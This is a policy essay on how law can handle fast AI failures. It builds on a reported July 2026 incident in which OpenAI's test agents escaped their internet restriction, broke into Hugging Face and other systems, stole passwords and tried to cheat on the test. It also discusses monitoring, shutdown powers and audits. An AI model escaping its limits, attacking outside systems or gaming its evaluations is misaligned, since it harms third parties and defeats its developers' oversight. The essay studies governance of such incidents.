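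Lawmakers could decide in advance who has authority in an emergency, because a dispute over who is in charge would delay the response. They could leave the technical standards to regulators, who can correct mistakes in later revisions.

### How much depends on speed

If the $500 billion of harm built up over ten years instead of two days, it would still be 50 times what the company could pay. But victims could sue after the first billion, while the company still had money, and a judge could order it to stop. Lawmakers could pass a rule in the third year. When the harm happens in two days, there is no time to limit the damage in these ways.

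| Argument for acting in advance | What it requires | What speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Liability deters too little | Harm larger than the company's assets and insurance | Less time to sue or obtain a court order before the harm grows |
| Waiting has a value | Irreversible harm, and a wait that teaches something | A lower chance of reversing adoption in time |
| Later rules come too late | A failure faster than lawmaking, and a first failure that society can't afford | The argument depends on it |

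Speed alone does not justify acting before harm occurs. If an agent does $1 million of repairable damage in five minutes, ordinary liability can deal with it. Critics who doubt that AI failures will escalate quickly could still accept compulsory testing or insurance because the harm might be large or permanent, but they would have much less reason to support a power to shut systems down within hours.

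## The case against special rules for fast failures

Critics oppose special rules for fast AI failures for different reasons. Some think existing law and company practice are good enough. Others think AI failures are unlikely to escalate, because society adopts AI slowly and has time to build defences. Still others argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and job loss. These objections are not entirely consistent, since someone who thinks lawmakers neglect discrimination by AI presumably doesn't think existing law is good enough.

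### Existing law and company practice

Many dangerous activities already have a regulator. In the US, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and argue that people who call AI regulation a "wild west" overlook the rules about how people use models. Bommasani and colleagues say more cautiously that existing regulators may be able to deal with dangers that incident reports reveal without new powers specific to AI, but they also want governments to look for gaps.

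The table lists some existing powers, mostly American, that could apply to a failing model.

| Existing power | What it can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulation, as in medicine or aviation | Take an unsafe product off the market or suspend a licence | A developer's own tests, and general-purpose agents that belong to no sector |
| Computer crime law | Let police trace a break-in and seize equipment | Failures with no offender |
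| Court orders and liability | Make a known company stop, and later pay | Cases where the victim doesn't know whom to sue |
| Export controls | Make a company withdraw a model | Probably a US company's tests on its own computers |
| Designation as a supply-chain risk | Exclude a company from defence contracts | The company's other customers and its own use |
| Defense Production Act | Direct private industry for national defence | Any procedure for stopping an AI system |

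None of these powers would have stopped OpenAI's agents sooner in July 2026. Hugging Face contacted the FBI, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*, but no person had set out to break in. A court order needs a defendant, and Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible until 20 July. A special power to order a shutdown would also have failed for that reason. Nothing in the table required OpenAI to monitor its own tests, which was a more serious gap.

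Export controls are the closest thing the US government has to a power to stop an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In a separate Lawfare article, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein is reported as arguing that export controls already work as a kill switch for frontier models, but with serious due-process problems. So the critics are right that the government isn't powerless, but if it relies on a law written for another purpose, companies may have little protection against a mistaken order.

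The argument that company practice makes special rules unnecessary is weaker. After the July incident, Anthropic reviewed its systems and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to DT Next. It might have found out much later if another company's failure had not prompted the review. OpenAI has since given its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause an activity, but it adopted that limit voluntarily and could drop it.

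Some people in the industry want governments to do more. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling on the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI (The New York Times, *When AI goes rogue*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that kill switches may need to be mandatory (Constantin, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, 2026). Companies sometimes welcome rules that hurt their rivals more, so these statements don't prove that new rules are necessary. But they suggest that some people who know the industry don't trust it to regulate itself.

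### Slow adoption and better defences

The objection that escalation is unlikely draws heavily on *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. A laboratory might improve a model overnight, but a hospital still needs a suitable product, trained staff and evidence of safety before it can use the model. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it.

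Their evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as to estimate the risk of crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption has grown in the more than two years since then, but the number of people who use a tool still doesn't show how much they depend on it.

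Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that an unreliable system would get control of anything important, because it would first have to prove itself on less important work. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a power station. For the few tasks that people are too slow to perform, such as parts of controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and keep people in charge of the whole system.

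The essay predicts that society will respond when a new danger appears, as regulators did when they added circuit breakers after the flash crash of 2010. But circuit breakers are themselves special rules for fast failures. Regulators could safely wait until after the crash to add them because most prices had recovered within the hour.

Slow adoption can limit a failure by leaving fewer systems exposed. The failure runs out of targets sooner, and it may also spread more slowly. The Slammer worm picked addresses at random, so if half as many machines had been vulnerable, each infected machine would have taken twice as long to find another. Infections would then have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, still much too fast for people to stop.

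The bigger problem for the argument is that a victim doesn't need to have adopted AI. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through ordinary weaknesses in its systems, and a company that had never used AI could have had the same weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for misuse, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent that attacks someone without its owner's knowledge.

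Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue for relying on defence. Society dealt with computer worms by improving operating systems, installing fixes faster and paying people who reported flaws, without having to restrict access to computers. Their other example is fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find weaknesses. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download one, yet they are now mainly used for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, because for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

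Defences usually improve between attacks, over months or years, so they help in an emergency only if they are already in place. For the very fastest failures, this supports the critics. No official could have stopped the Slammer worm in its first two minutes, but Microsoft had released a fix months earlier. A power to order a shutdown is more useful against failures that last hours or days and leave time to use it.

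AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the normal-technology view more completely. Among other things, it disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that controlling AI systems is enough if they remain misaligned. Much of this dispute concerns how capable AI will become and when. Even if the sceptics are right about that, a failure could still spread quickly, as the Slammer worm did without any intelligence.

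### How the sceptics revised their view in 2026

The 2026 incidents exposed a weakness in the original essay, which had placed AI's risks "primarily" in deployment rather than development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of models, some of them unreleased, so slow adoption by customers did not protect against the break-in.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underestimated how uneven AI's progress would be, and so how quickly models could improve at hacking. They now think it is plausible that AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and that the evidence is strong enough to justify urgent action.

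They still see the incidents mainly as a security problem and think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think security specialists have solved the problem, because controlling more capable agents will take more research. They also want practical tools based on existing research, standards for how AI companies organise themselves so that staff use those tools, and clear laws making companies liable for what their agents do.

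Kapoor and Narayanan argue that events have supported their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. The July agents left many traces, and the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. If this pattern holds, society should be able to learn from a series of minor failures before it faces a major one.

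But people can learn only from failures they notice. An agent that hid its tracks well might not appear in the evidence at all, and the Australian government learned of the June breach of its Medicare portal only in September. People also have to act on warnings. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test on 27 June but let the test continue. Finally, the damage from the same behaviour can vary greatly with the target. An agent that steals passwords from a company hosting datasets causes an expensive cleanup, but if it stole a water company's passwords, the first serious incident might not be small.

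### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. They wrote that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A UK House of Lords committee took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but it would not rule out a catastrophe and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for one.

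The distraction claim is partly about people's attention, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

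Each participant either saw no headlines or read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

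As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
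| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

If reading about catastrophe distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so some striking results would probably appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only clearly significant effect in the table is the increase of 0.18, so reading about catastrophe may have made people slightly more worried about present harms.

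A survey experiment can't show how lawmakers spend their time. People can worry about two things at once, but a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on loss of control aren't available for discrimination in hiring. The participants also read only five headlines, whereas lawmakers have had years of news coverage and meetings with lobbyists. A more direct test would compare the hearings, staff and enforcement budgets devoted to discrimination before and after catastrophic risk became a political subject. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, but that total doesn't show whether bills about catastrophe displaced any others.

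Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that catastrophe dominates public attention. They find that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern.

Fast failures also differ from human extinction, the subject of most of these criticisms and experiments. Knight Capital's faulty trading program and CrowdStrike's faulty update did their damage years ago, without advanced AI. Rules for detecting and stopping such failures could help with some present harms, such as fraud by automated agents. They wouldn't help someone whom an algorithm unfairly refuses a loan, so they do compete with discrimination laws for lawmakers' time. Still, someone can oppose emergency powers and support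 laws against discrimination. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes.

A newer version of the distraction claim concerns the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the term makes good headlines but obscures important issues, and Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, says it lets companies avoid responsibility. Higgins points out that OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted some of the agents that got into government databases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, did get past a restriction, though a poor one, since they were supposed to have no internet access. The criticism is a good reason to hold developers responsible, but someone still has to stop the agents, whatever they are called.

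### The complaint that response is neglected

Researchers who study emergencies make the opposite complaint. Gruetzemacher finds that almost all work on loss of control deals with alignment and prevention, and very little with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. Most of the work he considers directly relevant had appeared within the previous year. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the break-in exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy".

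In 2024, Kolt criticized proposals such as the EU's AI Act for focusing mainly on immediate risks. That is less true now that the EU's Code of Practice covers large-scale risks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI reported the July incident to the European regulator, and that US state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. The European example doesn't support the argument that existing law suffices, because the AI Act is itself a special law for AI.

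Both complaints about attention could be correct, because politicians may talk a great deal about catastrophe without deciding who would respond to one on a weekend. Kapoor and Narayanan also think governments neglect preparation, and their May 2026 essay suggests why. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting an AI company may require only a decision by the president, so it looks attractive even when it achieves less.

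### What special rules might cost

Rules can delay useful products, and if a medical tool is delayed, people may die without anyone ever tracing their deaths to the rule. The amount of harm depends on the kind of rule. A compulsory test slows every release, including the great majority that would have been safe. An emergency power does much less harm until someone uses it, but then the harm may be much greater, because people lose a service they already depend on.

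Unsafe AI also does harm, and RAND argues that AI's value depends on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Clear rules can speed up adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of small drones, whose numbers rose rapidly after the US aviation regulator set rules for them in 2016. The paper calls the choice between regulation and adoption a false one, but warns that badly drawn regulatory categories can keep an industry in its early form.

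Large companies can usually afford new duties more easily than small ones. Suppose meeting a legal standard for monitoring agents costs $5 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, but a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. Lawmakers can exempt small developers by setting a threshold, such as how much computing power a developer uses or how many people use its product. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want governments to be able to change them as technology changes. An exemption also leaves a gap, because a small company's agent can break into the same servers as a large company's.

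Rules that drove small developers out of the market could make fast failures worse. More businesses would then depend on the same few models, so one fault or successful attack would reach more of them at once. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. The argument applies most strongly to licences and to bans on open weights, which limit who may build or distribute a model. Requiring companies to be able to stop their own agents does much less to reduce the number of developers.

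A national rule may also impose these costs without providing much protection from AI systems abroad. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'* (Hale, 2026). Its headline quotes a warning about still being "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". That is a reason to doubt that one country's switch could protect it from every dangerous system, though it could still work on systems running within its borders.

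The most serious concern is that special rules would give governments too much power. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan use these cases to argue that governments often overreact to new technology, and that AI controls would have to become stricter as powerful models became cheaper to build. They don't measure how often governments overreact, and they mention a contrary case, in which the public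 accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

A shutdown power would need clear limits to avoid this danger. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) says it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. But declining to pass a new law wouldn't remove the government's existing powers. Congress could write a shutdown law with a narrower purpose and a quicker appeal than export controls offer, and forbid officials from using the older powers instead.

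Kapoor and Narayanan propose three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification. It restricts an activity because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A president's use of emergency powers to withdraw a model because criminals might misuse it would show all three signs. Requiring a licence to release open weights would show the first two, even if Congress approved it. An order to stop a developer's agents while they were breaking into another company would show none, if Congress had authorised regulators in advance to issue it.

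## Safety rules before release and during internal use

A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would never have applied to it, so a rule's timing can matter as much as its requirements. A developer may train, test and use a model on its own computers for months before release. During that time, the model sometimes has access to code and passwords, and a route to the internet. Release is still a natural point for a safety check because customers then start to depend on the model.

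### How an if-then rule works

Under an if-then rule, if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous capability, the developer must have a named safeguard in place before going further. People who disagree about how dangerous models will become can accept the same rule. Someone who thinks models will never become dangerous expects the rule to require only testing, since no model would ever meet the condition.

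Lawmakers writing such a rule must decide which developers it covers, what those developers must test, which results count as dangerous, how developers must respond to them, and who checks. Suppose a rule covers any developer that uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The developer must test whether the model can break into computer networks without help, using 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person about eight hours. If the model completes at least half of them, the developer must cut it off from the internet, monitor its written reasoning and keep someone on duty who can stop it. An outside evaluator repeats some of the tests and inspects the safeguards.

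A model that completes 42 of the 100 tasks seems to be below the threshold, but the tasks are only a sample of those it might attempt. If p is the share it completes and n is the number of tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error here is about 10 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could be as high as 52%. If the rule requires the developer to show that a model is below the threshold, the highest passing score is 40% with 100 tasks and 45% with 400, so a developer that tests more thoroughly can avoid some unnecessary restrictions.

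The model may also improve between tests. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete at about three months. If hacking follows the same trend, a model that can manage four-hour tasks at one quarterly test will manage eight-hour tasks by the next. To prevent a gap, the rule should require the safeguards once the model can manage tasks of

8 × 2^(−t/d) hours

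where t is the time between tests and d is the doubling time. That gives four hours for quarterly tests but only half an hour for yearly ones. A threshold of half an hour would restrict many harmless models, so frequent testing allows a more lenient rule.

A more awkward problem is that the test itself takes place without safeguards if they become compulsory only after a model reaches the threshold. The July incident exposed this problem, since OpenAI was running roughly this kind of test and had removed safeguards to find out the most its models could do. A better rule would base the safeguards for testing on a forecast, such as the previous model's score plus an allowance for improvement. The developer would then use the measured result to decide what the model would be allowed to do after the test. Even that result might be wrong, since the agents in the July test were trying to cheat.

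### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from just before the law passed, describes a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

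Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and describes its safeguards. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. In effect, the company writes its own if-then rule, choosing both the threshold and the safeguard, and the state can penalise it for breaking that rule. Before passing the bill, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

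SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models. A developer's framework must explain how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively within the company, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 therefore applied to OpenAI before the July test, but it didn't require the company to monitor the agents or keep them off the internet. A developer might also argue that a short test is not extensive internal use. A quarterly summary couldn't help much in an attack that lasted a few days. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by failing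 to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. A court could still hold the company responsible, but only after the damage had occurred.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the best defence of light regulation. Companies have much of the expertise, and a premature rule could lock in a bad policy, so California's SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards while collecting evidence for later laws. That evidence is useful only if lawmakers act on it, and the report says that California also needs better ways to evaluate models and must respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

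### Europe and China

The EU's Code of Practice is closer to a full if-then rule. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are compulsory. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, one-tenth of California's threshold, poses a large-scale risk. Under the code, a developer defines levels of risk in advance, including for cyberattacks and loss of control, and states which it would accept. It also tests the model at chosen points during development. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must usually take part too.

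As written, these commitments could have stopped the July test, because they cover development as well as release. But the developer still judges its own risks, and its full report on a model is due only around the time of release. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how firmly the duties bind a developer that never sells its model. The July incident also involved a public model, since some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released.

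China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so they would not have covered the July test. A framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed in 2025 sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable danger. The developer should strengthen safeguards and limit the model's use if it crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a red line. The framework could catch a dangerous model before release, but it is voluntary and depends on the developer noticing that its model has crossed a line.

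### Who checks the developer

Most of these rules rely on developers to assess themselves. An early version of SB 53 required yearly independent audits. A later version postponed them until 2030, and the legislature then dropped them. California returned to the idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

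SB 813 provides for a commission to write the standards that auditors apply. The Assembly committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the bill as it stood in July, describes two levels of standard: a minimum one for whether an AI system complies with state law, and an advanced one for whether it goes well beyond that. Auditors with enough expertise can become "independent verification organizations", which assess systems against the advanced standard. Under the July version, the state had until July 2027 to set up the commission, and failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a company liable.

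SB 813 doesn't require a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so it would not have stopped the July test. Its supporters see it as groundwork, because a law can't sensibly demand audits before people agree on what a good audit is. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That criticism is fair for a commission covering the whole economy, but weaker for frontier models, where a small group of specialists could concentrate on a few dangerous capabilities.

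Mandatory audits can also miss the danger. SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the law and following their own frameworks. If a company's framework doesn't cover monitoring of hacking tests, an auditor could report that the company had followed it even while unmonitored agents attacked another firm. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would require licensed auditors to judge whether the framework itself is adequate, monitor compliance continuously, and report twice a year.

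The draft, which its sponsors have not formally introduced, would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). OpenAI backed SB 813 but would prefer federal assessments, with consistent rules on evaluators' qualifications and access to secret information, according to MLex (2026). A single national standard would save companies from repeating the same audit in several states. But if Congress overrode the state laws and then wrote a weak standard, no state could correct it for three years.

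Licensing gives the government more control than auditing, because a company needs permission to proceed. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot measure under which a commission would certify frontier companies each year and could, in limited circumstances, delay a company's plans to expand its models' capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for a system modelled on aviation safety, in which a qualified outsider tests a model for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

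Blocking a release would not have affected a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal covered more, since it would give evaluators access to a company's most capable models and let them publish their disagreements with the company. What evaluators learned would still depend on which model they examined and when. An evaluator who examined OpenAI's newest model in April would have learned nothing about agents that first reached the internet in late May.

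### Early access for the US government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

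Testing under the order covers the capability that mattered in July, and the government may have secret knowledge of cyberattacks that a private evaluator lacks. The order also lets developers discuss models that are still under development. But the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and OpenAI had no plan to release its research model. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, and the incident was over by then.

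The order also requires no specific safeguards for covered models and sets no consequences for bad test results. It expressly rules out using the section to create a compulsory licence. Yet ten days after signing it, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A company therefore can't be sure what will happen if its model does badly in the tests. With a written rule, it would at least know which results would lead to which restrictions.

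### California's proposals after the July incident

On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency, advised by outside experts, recommended much stronger rules in a report. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. It could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The agency also recommended an emergency shutdown power and shorter deadlines for reporting incidents.

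These recommendations don't yet bind anyone. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced bills based on the report.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of two of the bills, describes one of them, AB 1, as a tougher SB 53 with better enforcement. The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 and place evaluators inside frontier companies. Of the proposals, it is the best suited to a failure like July's, because an evaluator in the building might have seen the alert of 27 June and objected when OpenAI's staff let the test continue. The benefit would depend on whether the company had to show evaluators such alerts and whether anyone had to listen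 to their objections.

The other bill, SB 27, mainly addresses the pace of AI development. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and require a delay before a company uses a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

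A limit on the share of computing power used for research doesn't limit the total amount. A company allowed to use 25% of its computers for research could double that research by doubling its total number of computers. The limit would also do little about a failure like July's, because a dangerous test may need only a small fraction of a company's computers. SB 27 is better suited to the danger that AI progress will outpace every other safety rule.

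### Pausing development

The most sweeping proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

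If the pause had begun before OpenAI trained its research model, the model that attacked Hugging Face would not have existed, a result no other proposal could have achieved. A pause on new models would not by itself make tests of existing models safe, so the new department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to resist shutdown or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

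The definitions could be a serious problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Depending on how a court read "broad range", some existing models might qualify. The bill also bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence, one of which is the capacity to deceive humans. Taken literally, that could cover a very large number of models.

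*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it has not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek an agreement but would not delay the domestic pause until one is reached.

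| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | When it first applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Internal use | Mainly the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | In force, but companies choose whether to sign | Development | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, and the EU regulator |
| Shanghai framework | Voluntary proposal | Development | Mainly the developer |
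| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September | When a company seeks an audit | Registered auditors |
| June executive order | In force, but participation is voluntary | Before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations, with bills introduced in December | Training | Independent evaluators and the state |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Not passed | Before development | A new federal department |

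### What one company's delay can achieve

A company can also slow down without a law. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run it. According to an extract in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

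Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the race. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The effect can be this small because a rival may reach a dangerous capability first. Suppose Anthropic would have reached it two weeks before its nearest rival. If Anthropic alone delays by six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only two weeks later. If Anthropic would have come second, its delay postpones nothing. The postponement is at most as long as the delay or the company's lead, whichever is shorter. It may be shorter still in this case because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

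If every leading US company waited six weeks, that could postpone advanced AI by close to six weeks. But Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so an American delay longer than that would let Chinese developers build it first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants an early pause in AI research to gain time for negotiations. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

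The estimate of two to three days doesn't measure everything the delay might achieve. Using the six weeks to protect Anthropic's model from theft would be valuable even if rivals didn't slow down. But outsiders can't easily tell how much safer the model has become, and Anthropic could shorten the next delay if a competitor pulled ahead.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule for internal use, under which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. SB 27 would require every frontier developer to observe a delay of this kind, so that a careful company would not fall behind competitors by waiting. Two weeks is enough time to run many tests, but the July agents took only a few days to get from a test into another company's servers, so the model would have to be securely contained before the waiting period began.

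## Monitoring and deadlines for reporting incidents

When a safety rule fails to prevent an incident, the speed of the response depends on how soon a warning reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test on 27 June 2026, almost two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but let the test continue. California now wants companies to report most serious incidents to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only if the law makes an incident reportable while there is still time to stop it, and California's current law probably didn't cover the July attack.

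### From the first signal to an official

A warning usually starts in a log, the record that software keeps of what an agent has done. A monitoring tool flags an odd entry, such as a login with a password the agent shouldn't have. An analyst decides whether it matters and tells a manager, who can pause the agent. If the law might require a report, the company's lawyers compare the incident with the legal definition and write to the government. The official who reads the report may then have to pass it to another agency that has the power to act.

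A warning can stall at several points before it reaches a regulator. The log may be gone, because early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company knows about it, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An analyst may misjudge the alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Lawyers may want to be certain before they tell the regulator.

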